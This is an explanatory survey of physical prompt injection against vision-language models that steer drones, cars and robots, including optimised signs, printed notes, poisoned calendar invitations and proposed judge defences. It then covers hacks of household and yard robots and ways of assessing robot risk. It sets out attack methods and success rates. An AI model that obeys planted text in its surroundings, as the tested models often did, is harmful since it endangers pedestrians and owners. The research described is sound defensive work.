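The meaning of written words can mislead some newer machines, whereas a sticker that makes a detector miss a stop sign works through its visual pattern. The newer machines run on a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in pictures and text together and answers in text. When such a model chooses the actions of a car, drone or robot, anyone who can put up a legible sign can try to give it instructions.

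A conventional sign detector picks each label from a fixed list, so a billboard with "TURN RIGHT" on it normally matches nothing and has no effect. A machine that can read any text can handle a handwritten detour notice that no developer thought of, but the billboard can also influence it.

### One model for the scene and the instruction

A vision-language model combines a camera image with a user's instruction in three steps:

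1. One component turns the image into lists of numbers.
2. Another component turns the instruction into lists of the same kind.
3. A language model works on all the numbers together and writes an answer, such as "brake", which other software carries out.

A machine receives words on a wall as part of an image and the user's order as text, but it later converts both into the same kind of data. Nothing records who wrote the words on the wall or whether that person had the authority to give orders. Developers train language models to follow written instructions, and the models don't reliably distinguish a command from information that contains one.

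In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that an AI system reads, and the system treats the text as an instruction. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to AI agents that read web pages and documents. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) points out that words in a picture can be harder to catch because they get past safety filters that check only text.

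An experiment in simulated homes suggests that models may even be less wary of words in the scene than of words from the user. In *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave a model harmful instructions, such as orders to break things. The instructions succeeded 29% of the time when given directly, but 57% of the time when the same words appeared in the picture.

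In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used injected text to operate devices in a real home. They hid instructions in calendar invitations to a user of Google's Gemini assistant. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the invitations and later switched off lights, opened shutters and turned on a boiler. Google added protections after the researchers reported the problem. The attacker needed only to send an invitation. Someone has to put up a printed sign in person, but the sign can affect every machine that passes it.

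### CHAI: signs for drones and cars

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", is the best-known study of such signs. Its attacker can't touch the vehicle or its software but can show text to its camera. The attacker also knows the vehicle's task and standing instructions, and can test signs on the same model beforehand. That is realistic if a drone uses a public model, but much less so if it uses a company's private one.

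The attack searches for a sign π, meaning a choice of words and colours, that works on as many pictures as possible:

maximise over π: the number of pictures i for which f(p, picture i with sign π) = the attacker's target

Here f is the model and p is its instruction. The search begins with a separate language model, which proposes short phrases and builds a list of promising ones, using feedback on which ones failed. An optimiser then tries combinations of phrases and colours, concentrating on those that work best. As with stickers on road signs, a sign optimised over many views works better from new ones. A sign made for a single picture succeeded 84% of the time on that picture and 48% of the time on new pictures, while a sign made for many pictures succeeded 71% of the time on new ones.

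Burbano and colleagues tested three tasks with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL. The drone had to choose an empty roof for an emergency landing, and the sign directed it to a crowded one. In the driving task, the sign tried to make a car choose a dangerous action, such as moving off while pedestrians were crossing. In the tracking task, a drone was looking for a police car and the sign was on a civilian one. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, on pictures that the search had not used:

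| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

The columns without a sign matter because a model can make the dangerous choice unprompted. InternVL did so in a third of the driving tests, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was much more reliable without a sign and much easier to mislead with one, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. (Their introduction gives a success rate of up to 95.5% for tracking, but their results table gives about 92%.)

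The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance, but both helped. In the landing task, GPT-4o followed a sign with badly chosen words and optimised colours 6% of the time, and one with well-chosen words and plain colours 26% of the time. Optimising both raised this to 73%.

Those tests used still pictures. In a flight simulator, where the view changed during the approach, the drone always chose the safer roof when there was no sign, but landed on the hazardous one in 92% of runs with a sign.

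The team also printed signs and tested them on a small robotic car with a real camera. Another robotic car blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. With a sign on the obstacle or beside it, GPT-4o gave the command to keep driving 88% to 93% of the time, compared with 4% without a sign. InternVL did so 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 17% without a sign. The evaluation used photographs from the car's camera, so these figures seem to count wrong commands rather than collisions.

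In one case GPT-4o identified the obstacle and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then took the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The error was in planning rather than perception, as it is when a car stops for a harmless box, though here the model wrongly decided to go forward.

### Notes, stickers and labels

In CHAI the attacker knows the vehicle's instructions. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, tested attacks that don't require this knowledge. They chose text that models could read easily, put it on everyday objects such as paper bags, and placed the objects where a model was likely to look. On a real camera-equipped vehicle, the attacks succeeded 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. They counted an attack as successful whenever the attacker's target word appeared in the model's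 answer, which is a looser test than requiring the vehicle to move wrongly.

These signs worked only at short range. They succeeded against GPT-4o 93% of the time at 1 metre, 70% at 4 metres and 36% at 5 metres, and only 12% when the camera viewed the text from 60 degrees to the side. Darkness made little difference. A car at 30 mph covers 5 metres in under 0.4 seconds, so a sign the size of a paper bag would be useless against ordinary traffic. But a sign ten times as wide looks the same size from ten times as far away, so a billboard could work at a much longer range.

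An attacker who simply writes a note does worse. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put printed notes on a table where a robot arm had to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They wrote 20 notes of four kinds: labels for places, changes to the sorting rule, messages that seemed to come from an authority, and direct contradictions of the command. GPT-4o made the choice the attacker wanted in 27.0% of trials, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL in 5.0%.

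The camera and notes were real, but the arm never moved, because the study scored only the written plans. Its 5,670 trials were 567 combinations of model, picture and command, each run ten times with settings that keep the answers nearly constant, so the repeated runs add little evidence.

Samarakoon and colleagues also looked at the explanations the models gave. A note rarely worked unless the explanation mentioned it, but models often mentioned a note without obeying it. Roughly,

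chance that a note works = chance that the model takes it into account × chance that it then obeys

In a hypothetical example, one model takes 90% of notes into account and obeys 30% of those, while another takes 30% into account and obeys 90% of those, so both obey 27% of all notes. Covering up text would help both models by reducing the share of notes they take into account, while teaching a model to distrust notes reduces the share of those that it obeys.

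Text can also mislead a robot without giving it an order. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, put stickers naming an object, such as a cup, around simulated homes. A robot sent to fetch that object took the wrong thing in 40 of 59 episodes (67.8%). The robot stored the false label in its map of the home, so the mistake persisted after the sticker was out of view, much as some cars keep a false road sign in memory.

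This result depends on how the researchers built the robot. Its original object detector doesn't respond to written words, so they added CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and let it overrule the detector. The 59 episodes come from a set of 1,199, most of which the robot couldn't complete even without stickers. The study shows what could happen to robots that rely on CLIP or similar models, but it didn't measure how many robots rely on them.

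In one of two other studies that filmed no text, Li and colleagues digitally pasted instructions onto the camera images of a simulated home. The attacks' success rate, as judged by another AI model, ranged from 21% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 to 75% against Qwen3-VL. They also tested denial of service, using text meant to make the robot abandon harmless tasks. The share of tasks that GPT-4o planned successfully fell from 53% to 13%.

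Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, added an attacker's words directly to the list of things a robot had observed in a simulated kitchen. A plain order achieved 20% of the attacker's goal on average, but the same order disguised as a kitchen notice achieved 70%. A longer goal with four dependent steps was much harder to achieve. They call their rates an upper bound because a real camera would misread or miss some of the text.

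The kitchen study also tested whether a label seen by one robot can affect another. A single call to the language model chose the actions of two robots, Alice and Bob, with Alice's observations listed before Bob's. Bob acted on the label's text in all five runs when only Alice's observations contained it, but Alice never acted on it when only Bob's did. A repeat of the Alice test gave three runs out of five, so such small samples give only rough estimates. When each robot had its own call, the text did not spread in any of five runs. A more carefully written text still reached Bob through the robots' shared memory, and he acted on it in one run of five.

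In 13 of 30 runs with several robots, the team completed both its assigned task and the attacker's. An owner who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would not have noticed the attack.

| Study | How the text reached the model | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues, robotic car | Printed sign, real camera | Command to drive on | 42–93% |
| Ling and colleagues, vehicle | Printed text, real camera | Target word in the answer | 80–98% |
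| Samarakoon and colleagues | Printed note, real camera | Attacker's choice in the plan | 5–29% |
| Iranmanesh and Liu | Sticker in a simulated home | Wrong object fetched | 68% |
| Li and colleagues | Text pasted onto simulated images | Harmful behaviour, judged by an AI model | 21–75% |
| Nagaraja and colleagues, one robot | Text added to the robot's observations | Share of harmful steps completed | 20–70% |

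The real-camera studies include both the highest and the lowest rates, so the way the text reached the model doesn't explain most of the variation. All three used GPT-4o, which followed optimised or carefully selected text about nine times in ten but plain notes only about one time in four. Much of that gap probably comes from how much effort went into preparing the text, though the tasks also differed.

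A robot also has to be able to carry out a bad plan. Liu and colleagues inserted false descriptions of the scene inside the robot's software, which takes more access than putting up a sign. Their method beat earlier attacks by up to 89.32% in planning but by at most 43.69% in execution, because a robot can't carry out a plan that involves an object it can't reach or an action it can't perform. In the simulated kitchen, by contrast, nearly every harmful action the model attempted succeeded. Actions fail more often in real kitchens, so rates that count only plans probably overstate the harm.

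### "Road Closed" and "TURN RIGHT"

Covering all text in the image was the strongest defence Ling and colleagues tried, but it also removes signs that the machine needs. A car that can't read "Road Closed" may drive into a trench. Some researchers want robots to read more signs, and *LIBERO-VIFO* (2026) proposes a system of signs designed for robots that work closely with people.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem trust boundary confusion. In ordinary software, a trust boundary separates commands the system should obey from outside data it should only process. On a street, a self-driving car receives both through its camera. If its passenger tells it to drive ahead, the car must still obey a "Road Closed" sign, which overrides the passenger, but ignore a billboard that reads "TURN RIGHT", which has no authority to do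 so.

The words on a sign aren't enough to determine whether a machine should follow it. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with three "TURN RIGHT" signs. One directs a car around a roadblock, one has nothing to do with its route, and one would send it off a cliff. A machine has to judge a sign by its surroundings, as a human driver does.

They tested seven models with both helpful and misleading text. Most of the models could read the text well, but many ignored it when planning. GPT-5 followed no misleading text in the image-editing test, but it also followed only 3.7% of the helpful warnings. A car that behaved this way would be hard to hijack with misleading signs, but it would also ignore a real "Road Closed" sign.

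### A judge between the camera and the plan

Chang and colleagues propose splitting the work into three calls to the model:

1. **Observation.** The model lists all the text and symbols in the image, without deciding what to do about them.
2. **Judgement.** It compares the list with the user's instruction and a set of safety rules, then labels the text as helpful or misleading.
3. **Action.** If the text is helpful, the model follows it in place of the user's instruction. If the text is misleading, the model ignores it and does what the user asked.

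The most detailed results come from photo-editing software. For this software, the helpful texts were notices such as copyright warnings, and the misleading ones were instructions to make a different or unsafe edit.

| Model | Misleading text followed, before → after | Helpful text followed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% → 0.7% | 65.0% → 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.7% → 97.0% |
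| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% → 0.7% | 45.3% → 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% → 3.3% | 9.3% → 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5% → 0.7% | 2.0% → 90.0% |
| InternVL3 | 3.0% → 2.3% | 5.0% → 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.0% → 38.0% |

The models improved more at following helpful text than at ignoring misleading text, since most of them seldom followed misleading text to begin with. A filter that removed all embedded instructions stopped every misleading text, but it also kept the models from following any helpful text.

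Neither of the first two steps was enough alone. With only the observation step, Gemini followed misleading text 36.0% of the time, up from 5.5%, probably because copying the words out drew attention to them. With only the judgement step, it followed almost no helpful text.

The defence needs three model calls, where an undefended system needs one. If each call took one second, a car at 30 mph would travel about 40 metres before it had a plan, compared with 13 metres without the defence. The defence is also weak against invisible image changes that an attacker computes with full access to the model. It cut the success rate of misleading changes of this kind from 94% to 56%, whereas ordinary JPEG compression cut it to under 4%. Such changes are a problem mainly for software that accepts uploaded pictures.

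There is less evidence for machines that move. Across image editing and simulated household tasks, the defence reduced the average success rate of misleading text to 2.46%. The "Road Closed" and "TURN RIGHT" cases are single examples on edited street photographs. The undefended model chose to drive on at the closed road and to turn at the billboard, while the defended model got both right. In a test with a real robot arm, the defended system followed a handwritten wet-paint warning and ignored irrelevant words in artwork. These examples show that the method can work, but not how often it would work on a road.

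More fundamentally, the judge can assess whether a sign is plausible but can't check who put it there. A fake "Road Closed" sign in a believable place looks just like a real one, so the defence would tell the car to obey it, giving the attacker the same result as placing a traffic cone. Chang and colleagues themselves warn that authoritative-sounding wording may get past the judge.

Requiring signs to prove where they came from would help in a closed setting, such as a home where a smart speaker obeys only members of the household. Burbano and colleagues argue that this fails on public streets and in disaster zones, where a machine may have to follow a stranger's instructions. They note that driverless cars already have trouble with workers directing traffic around roadworks. In their view, a machine should check whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation. This check would catch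 an order to drive at pedestrians, but not a polite request to wait.

### Models on the road and in the home

None of these experiments tested a commercial driverless car or household robot. The driving tests used research software and a small robotic car, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may resist such signs better, or may read them from further away.

Ling and colleagues note that vision-language models are still too slow for most safety-critical driving decisions, and that developers use them mainly in supporting roles such as describing a scene. But *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a vision-language model, trained with the help of Gemini, that already helps Waymo's cars interpret rare and complex scenes. Such a scene might well include an unfamiliar sign, but the car also uses lidar and radar data to decide how to drive. An 82%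 success rate for a research system that acts on the model's answer is therefore very weak evidence of how a robotaxi would respond.

In robotics the model often has a more direct role. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, for example, builds on a vision-language model to plan and carry out physical tasks. Such a robot has more time to process a scene than a car in traffic, and it works close enough to read a note on a table. It can hardly ignore all text, because homes and warehouses are full of labels it needs to read.

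## Robots that move through homes and public places

Machines can affect the objects around them, as well as being affected by objects such as traffic cones and printed notes. An attacker who takes over a household robot, or misleads it with a note on a table, can use whatever the robot can see, push or pick up. Even without an attack, a robot can make harmless objects hazardous.

### Three household robots in 2009

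Denning, Matuszek and colleagues at the University of Washington bought three models of household robot in 2008, when hardly anyone had studied what an attacker could do with one. They describe their experiments in *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots* (2009).

| | Rovio | Spykee | RoboSapien V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Home surveillance and remote visits | Toy spy for children | Toy humanoid |
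| Price | 350 dollars | 300 dollars | About 250 dollars |
| Sends video and sound | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect on objects | Pushes light things on the floor | Pushes light things on the floor | Grips and lifts small things |
| Controlled by | Wi-Fi or internet | Wi-Fi or internet | Infrared remote control |

It was easy to spy on a home through the Rovio robot. Its default account had no password, and even if the owner set one, anyone who could reach the robot over the network could still watch its video. The Spykee was a little better protected, but an eavesdropper could pick up its login details and drive it around. Owners could have prevented most of this by securing their home networks correctly.

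An attacker can drive a robot with a camera into another room, whereas a fixed webcam shows only what its owner points it at. The Spykee worried the researchers most because it might be in a child's bedroom, with the child managing its settings. It played a chime when someone logged on, but an attacker could immediately turn the volume down. Both robots made a noticeable noise when they moved, but people in a busy household might not wonder why a robot was in the wrong place.

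Denning and colleagues couldn't carry out any meaningful attack with the RoboSapien alone. The robot could reach the floor and anything up to about 50 centimetres above it, such as a coffee table or a wall socket. It could lift 250 grams and pick up a set of keys, usually after several tries. It couldn't strike a match, and it could grip a doorknob but was too weak to open the door. Its camera tracked objects but couldn't send images to anyone.

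### Keys held up to a camera

They then used two robots together. An attacker who had taken over the Rovio could watch the room through its camera while steering the RoboSapien from a distance with the toy's remote control and an infrared repeater. The RoboSapien picked up a set of keys and held them in front of the Rovio's camera. Other researchers had already shown how to copy a key from a photograph, so the team didn't copy these.

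Nobody had hacked the RoboSapien, which only obeyed its remote control. Its maker could have checked it carefully and found nothing wrong.

Let A be the set of abilities that an attack needs, and let C₁, C₂ and so on be the abilities of each robot in a home. Then

each robot is safe alone if no single C contains all of A

the home is at risk if C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … contains all of A

where ∪ means everything that the robots can do between them. To copy a key, the attacker has to grip it, film it and send the film out of the house. The RoboSapien could do the first and the Rovio could do the other two.

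Adding a robot to a home can only increase the capabilities an attacker could combine, and no manufacturer knows what else its customers own. If 50 models were on sale, a manufacturer would have to test 1,176 combinations (49 × 48 / 2) to check its own robot with every pair of other models, not counting phones, speakers and electronic locks.

The attack was awkward because someone had to install the infrared repeater beforehand, and anyone who could enter the house to do that could photograph the keys instead. Denning and colleagues point out that a hacked computer or another robot with an infrared port would serve the same purpose without anyone entering the house.

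### Embers, curtains and a bowl of grapes

In a list of design questions for future robots, Denning and colleagues also noted that a mobile robot could bring together things that people deliberately keep apart, such as fireplace embers and flammable curtains. None of their three robots could have done this.

Their other example needs much less skill. If a robot knocks a bowl of grapes off a coffee table, the grapes become a choking hazard for a toddler. The robot never touches the child or alters the grapes, but the table's height had kept them out of reach. In a home without small children, the same accident only makes a mess.

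A weak robot can also do damage by pushing objects off a height, because gravity supplies most of the energy. Pushing a 1-kilogram vase 10 centimetres to the top of a staircase with a force of 2 newtons takes 0.2 joules. If the vase then falls 3 metres, it gains about 29 joules, nearly 150 times as much. An attacker could also use a small robot to trip an elderly person who can't hear it coming, and the Rovio's maker advertised it for visiting elderly relatives.

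Some of these hazards are hard to see even for a robot that recognises every object, because the danger lies in how the objects are related. A list of dangerous objects would miss them. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot's arm can stay well clear of the pitcher and still drag it off the table. Similarly, a metal cup is harmless until someone puts it in a microwave.

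Tsai and colleagues focus mainly on robot failures in unfamiliar situations, but they note that an attack can trigger the same failures. Someone who knew that a robot ignored cords could cause a failure by laying one in its path.

The effect of blocking a robot also depends on what it is carrying. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. When the software accounted for the liquid's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. Stepping in front of an empty-handed robot only delays it, but if the robot is carrying hot soup, the sudden stop could scald someone.

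Current AI models often cause harm in tests of this kind. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes RoboRisk, a set of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks in which six leading models controlled a robot arm. They caused harm in 9% to 77% of tasks, depending on the model. The tasks deliberately include hazards and planted instructions, so these rates are much higher than would be expected in ordinary kitchen use. The large difference between models suggests that two robots with the same arm could pose very different risks in the same room if different models controlled them.

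The person who exploits a robot's weakness may live in the house with it. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) discusses users who ask for something mildly unsafe just to see whether the robot will do it.

### A delivery robot that kept bumping into a pedestrian

People on pavements encounter robots they never chose to have around. Ilia Shumailov, a computer scientist at Cambridge, tried to pass a small food-delivery robot near the Berkeley campus in California, and it suddenly accelerated and bumped into him. The robot, whose screen showed a smiling face throughout, kept doing this whatever he tried, until he gave up and stepped off the pavement.

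Anderson and Shumailov use this encounter in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* to argue that robots need manners. A person who bumps into someone apologises or steps back, and a dog that means harm usually growls first. The delivery robot gave no sign of what it was about to do, and Shumailov had no way to tell it that he felt threatened. This is one anecdote, and the paper doesn't explain why the robot behaved as it did. The danger depended on what was beside the pavement, since someone stepping off it could end up in traffic rather than on grass.

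On one view, manners work as a kind of security protocol. Computer security usually starts by checking who someone is, but a vehicle can't check the identity of every pedestrian or cow it meets. On a street, knowing what others intend is more useful, and people show their intentions through eye contact, small changes of speed and how close they stand.

A robot that can't tell a friendly stranger from a hostile one has to treat them alike. If it always gives way, anyone can hold it in place or drive it backwards by walking towards it. Anderson and Shumailov expected that people with a real grievance, such as couriers who fear losing their work, might stop robot vehicles by stepping into their path. A robot that never gives way will force people to move aside. Anderson and Shumailov suggest a hand sign that tells a robot to back off, although someone could also use it to turn away every delivery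 on a street.

People who can't reason with a robot may disable it. They have tipped over delivery robots, thrown tarpaulins over security robots and smeared sauce on their sensors. Anderson and Shumailov take the tipping as a sign that other pedestrians have had similar encounters, but some people probably do it for fun. A robot that has been tipped over can block the pavement for a wheelchair user.

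The paper also proposes an attack called stress jamming. Software can often detect an adversarial image more easily than it can resist one, so a sensibly designed robot might respond to such images by becoming more cautious. An attacker could then flood an area with them to keep every robot there slow and hesitant, even if the images fooled none of them. Anderson and Shumailov offer this as a challenge for future research and didn't test it.

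### Vacuum cleaners and garden robots

In 2009, an attacker usually had to be within range of a home's wireless network to reach a household robot, unless the owner had opened the robot to the internet. Many robots now connect to their manufacturer's servers, so one security mistake on those servers can expose thousands of homes.

In February 2026, a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a game controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how he reached other people's machines as well. He had access to live cameras and microphones on almost 7,000 devices in 24 countries, according to TechCentral.ie's *Software engineer creates international security incident over vacuum cleaner controller* (2026). The case is more worrying because he gained this access without trying to spy on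 anyone and without special knowledge of robots.

Garden robots had similar flaws. In May 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris showed that he could take over Yarbo's yard robots, which mow lawns and clear snow. *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026) reports that Makris was tracking more than 11,000 of them and could see through their cameras and get their owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and exact locations. Hollister used the data to find two owners at home, and both confirmed that the passwords Makris had obtained were correct.

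Makris also found 12 of the robots within 3 kilometres of a major power plant. Depending on where a robot is, its camera may show something much more sensitive than a family's lawn.

An attacker with access to a whole fleet can choose robots that are in a position to do harm. Suppose that at any moment only one robot in 1,000 is somewhere it could do serious harm, such as next to a sleeping child. An attacker who breaks into a single robot will probably not find it in such a place. In a fleet of 11,000, about 11 robots would be in such places at any moment, and the attacker could use the robots' cameras to help find them.

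Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found 38 flaws in three consumer robots:

- **A lawnmower.** It had stored 456 megabytes of three-dimensional maps of the property, including the boundaries. From this one machine, the team could reach 267 others and send them commands.
- **A window cleaner.** It accepted motor commands from any stranger within Bluetooth range, up to about 70 metres. The team concluded that an attacker could switch off the suction that holds it to the glass.
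- **A powered exoskeleton**, which straps to the legs and helps the wearer walk. It also accepted Bluetooth connections from strangers, and its commands include control of the motors.

The team reports no test in which the window-cleaning robot fell or the exoskeleton injured its wearer. The harm from a fall would depend on the height of the window, who is walking below, and whether the owner has attached a safety rope.

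Finding such flaws has become much easier. An AI tool guided by human operators took about 7 hours to find them in all three robots, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the flaws are of the same kinds as nearly 50 that the security company found in 2017. They also resemble those of 2009, when the Rovio sent its owner's password unencrypted. The lawnmower, for example, sent its location unencrypted every 30 seconds.

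### More strength and better hands

The newer machines can do much more to a room, or to a person, than those of 2009:

| Ability | Robots tested in 2009 | Robots reported in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Live video | Live video and three-dimensional maps |
| Pushing | Light objects on the floor | A mower of about 90 kilograms that can pin an adult down |
| Gripping | Keys, but too weak to open a door | Vacuum cleaner with an arm; humanoids |
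| Number exposed by one flaw | Usually those within wireless range | Thousands of vacuum cleaners or yard robots |

Hollister tested the strength of a Yarbo mower by lying down in front of it while Makris drove it from Germany. The mower climbed onto his chest and pinned him to the ground until Makris drove it off him. The blades weren't spinning, and the mower was in reverse so that its treads would reach him first. Most adults could get out of its way, but a toddler or someone asleep on the grass might not.

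Makris said that an attacker could also release the mower's emergency stop remotely and start the blades, though the test didn't include either. In a public statement, the company's co-founder accepted that Makris's core technical findings were accurate and said the company had disabled the remote connections and reset the shared passwords (Yarbo, 2026).

Robots with hands or arms are also reaching homes. Morris (2025) describes a Roborock vacuum cleaner with an arm that picks up small items from the floor. A humanoid with hands, a camera and an internet connection can both grip objects, as the RoboSapien could, and send video, as the Rovio could, so the attack with the keys would need only one robot.

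Researchers have repeatedly found ways to hack robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and robot dogs. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that anyone who found a certain web page could see where Unitree's Go1 robot dogs were and watch their camera feeds. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a flaw that gave an attacker within Bluetooth range full control of two humanoid models and two robot dogs. An infected robot could infect others nearby, so an attacker might control several in one building and combine their abilities.

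Another takeover of Unitree's G1 humanoid followed in August 2026. It required no password or Bluetooth pairing, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) adds that it was still unverified which software versions fix the problem.

The evidence that the G1 humanoid robot spies on its surroundings is limited. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) calls it a mobile surveillance system because it sends data about its own state to servers in China every five minutes. But *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which examined the same model, couldn't confirm that sound or video left the robot, only that it had the means to send them.

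In a few tests, attacks on robots have led to physical contact. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, reports a test in which a hacked robot stabbed a stand-in for a human hand. An attacker may not need to hack the robot. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, made a real humanoid hit an obstacle using only ordinary requests. This worked because the right safety settings depend on the task and the room.

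None of these cases involved an intruder who hurt someone. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes the practical risk to most British households as small, and few homes have a humanoid yet. The risk will grow as robots become more useful. In 2009 a toy robot was too weak to open a door for a burglar, but a robot that does housework will have to open doors routinely.

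## Assessing a risk that depends on the surroundings

Suppose a company has run 20 small delivery robots on a university campus for two years with little trouble. It now wants to use the same robots, with the same software, in the city centre. An assessment of the robot alone would give the same result as before, so a useful assessment has to cover the street as well. (The company and all its figures are invented.)

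An operational design domain lists the conditions in which developers intend a system to operate, including roads, places and weather. For the campus, the list might include paved paths at least 2 metres wide, daylight, no ice and hardly any cars. For the city, the company has to add narrower pavements, busy crossings and evening deliveries.

A list of the conditions in which a robot can operate usually covers what the robot can handle but leaves out people who might want to stop it. A street can meet those conditions at both eight in the evening and midnight, although the people there at midnight may be much more likely to tip a robot over.

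### Questions to start with

Denning and colleagues tested three household robots in 2009 and wrote 14 questions for designers. Nine are about the robot's function, mobility, actuators (the parts that move things), sensors, means of communication, intended users, intended place, the other people and animals there, and how its makers develop it. The other five are about whether the robot makes it easier to invade privacy, damage or break into property, injure people, cause emotional harm, or carry out an attack in combination with other devices.

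In the city, the answers about the delivery robot's motors, sensors and communications stay the same, but those about the place, the bystanders and nearby devices change. The robot will encounter guide dogs, for example, and Denning and colleagues ask designers to consider how animals might react. They also warn that a mobile robot may reach kinds of places nobody foresaw, where things are not adequately protected against it.

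The company can answer these questions by walking the new routes and writing down the objects, people and infrastructure there:

| In the city centre | What it means to the robot | What someone could do |
|---|---|---|
| Café signs and bins | Obstacles that narrow the pavement | Move them until the robot won't pass |
| A crossing with traffic lights | The only permitted way over the road | Stand in front of the robot halfway across |
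| Notices and posters | Possible instructions, if the robot can read | Put up a false notice |
| Crowds at night | People it must give way to | Surround it or tip it over |
| Bicycle couriers | Moving obstacles | Block a competitor |
| A busy mobile network | Its link to remote staff | Wait for an event that overloads the network |

The campus had bins and notices too, but it also had wide paths and few strangers. The table doesn't show which of these problems matters most, and the company can't test everything before it opens.

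*Computer Security and the Modern Home* (2013) provides a framework that helps to set priorities. It splits risk into how feasible an attack is, how attractive the device is to an attacker, and how much damage a successful attack would do. Feasibility and attractiveness together indicate how likely an attack is.

The article applies this to three imaginary products: a toy robot with a webcam, a bathroom scale that sends readings over Wi-Fi, and the siren of a burglar alarm. The toy is the riskiest, because it is exposed to attack and carries a camera and microphone near children. The scale is exposed too, but few attackers would want it, so a company that made both should concentrate on the toy. However, if the company marketed the same scale to people with eating disorders, false readings could do much more harm.

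The framework mainly measures what a device is worth to someone who has taken it over. A person who blocks a delivery robot doesn't control it and has no use for its camera, so the company has to add other motives, such as protest, amusement or free food. The article calls such ratings subjective and says it doesn't aim to predict attacks.

### Scores for driverless cars

DREAD is a scoring method named after its five ratings: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Exploitability means how easy an attack is to carry out. Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology*, used DREAD to rank 42 threats. "Tampering with the environment" got

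(4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2.8

Wong Paz and colleagues don't state the scale. The ratings in their table run from 1 to 4 and the averages from 2.4 to 3.8, so 2.8 is fairly low, and 30 of the 42 threats score higher. A higher exploitability rating must mean an easier attack, because they attribute the relatively high score for destroying sensors to how easy that is.

Tampering with the environment has an exploitability rating of 1, the lowest in the table. Yet people in San Francisco and Denver have blocked robotaxis with traffic cones, which took no technical skill.

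The comparison is a little unfair, because the row describes printed images and radio interference that mislead sensors, which are harder to arrange than a cone. But the table also has a row for printed patterns that confuse object detectors, and Wong Paz and colleagues rate it 4 for exploitability and 3.8 overall. None of the 42 rows describes an ordinary object that the car perceives correctly.

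Scoring a cone with the same method shows how much depends on the street:

| Attack | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the environment, as published | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Cone on a quiet street | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Cone that also holds up a bus and an ambulance | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

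The last two rows have the same car and the same cone, but their averages differ by 1.2 points, nearly as much as the highest and lowest scores in the published table differ. Averaging also hides the difference between the attacks in the first two rows, which have the same average although one is supposedly hard and dangerous and the other is easy and minor. Three of the published averages are also miscalculated. For example, a threat with ratings of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 should average 3.2, but the table gives 2.6.

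Multiplying likelihood by impact avoids some of these problems. *Risk Analysis Study of Fully Autonomous Vehicle* (Oham, Jurdak and Jha, 2019) uses a method from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, that rates each from 1 to 3. A product of 1 to 3 is a minor risk, 4 is major, and 6 or 9 is critical.

A cone attack is easy, so its likelihood would be 3. With an impact of 1, the product is 3 and the risk is minor, but with an impact of 2, the product is 6 and the risk is critical. An analyst needs to know what is behind the car to choose between 1 and 2 for a ten-minute stop.

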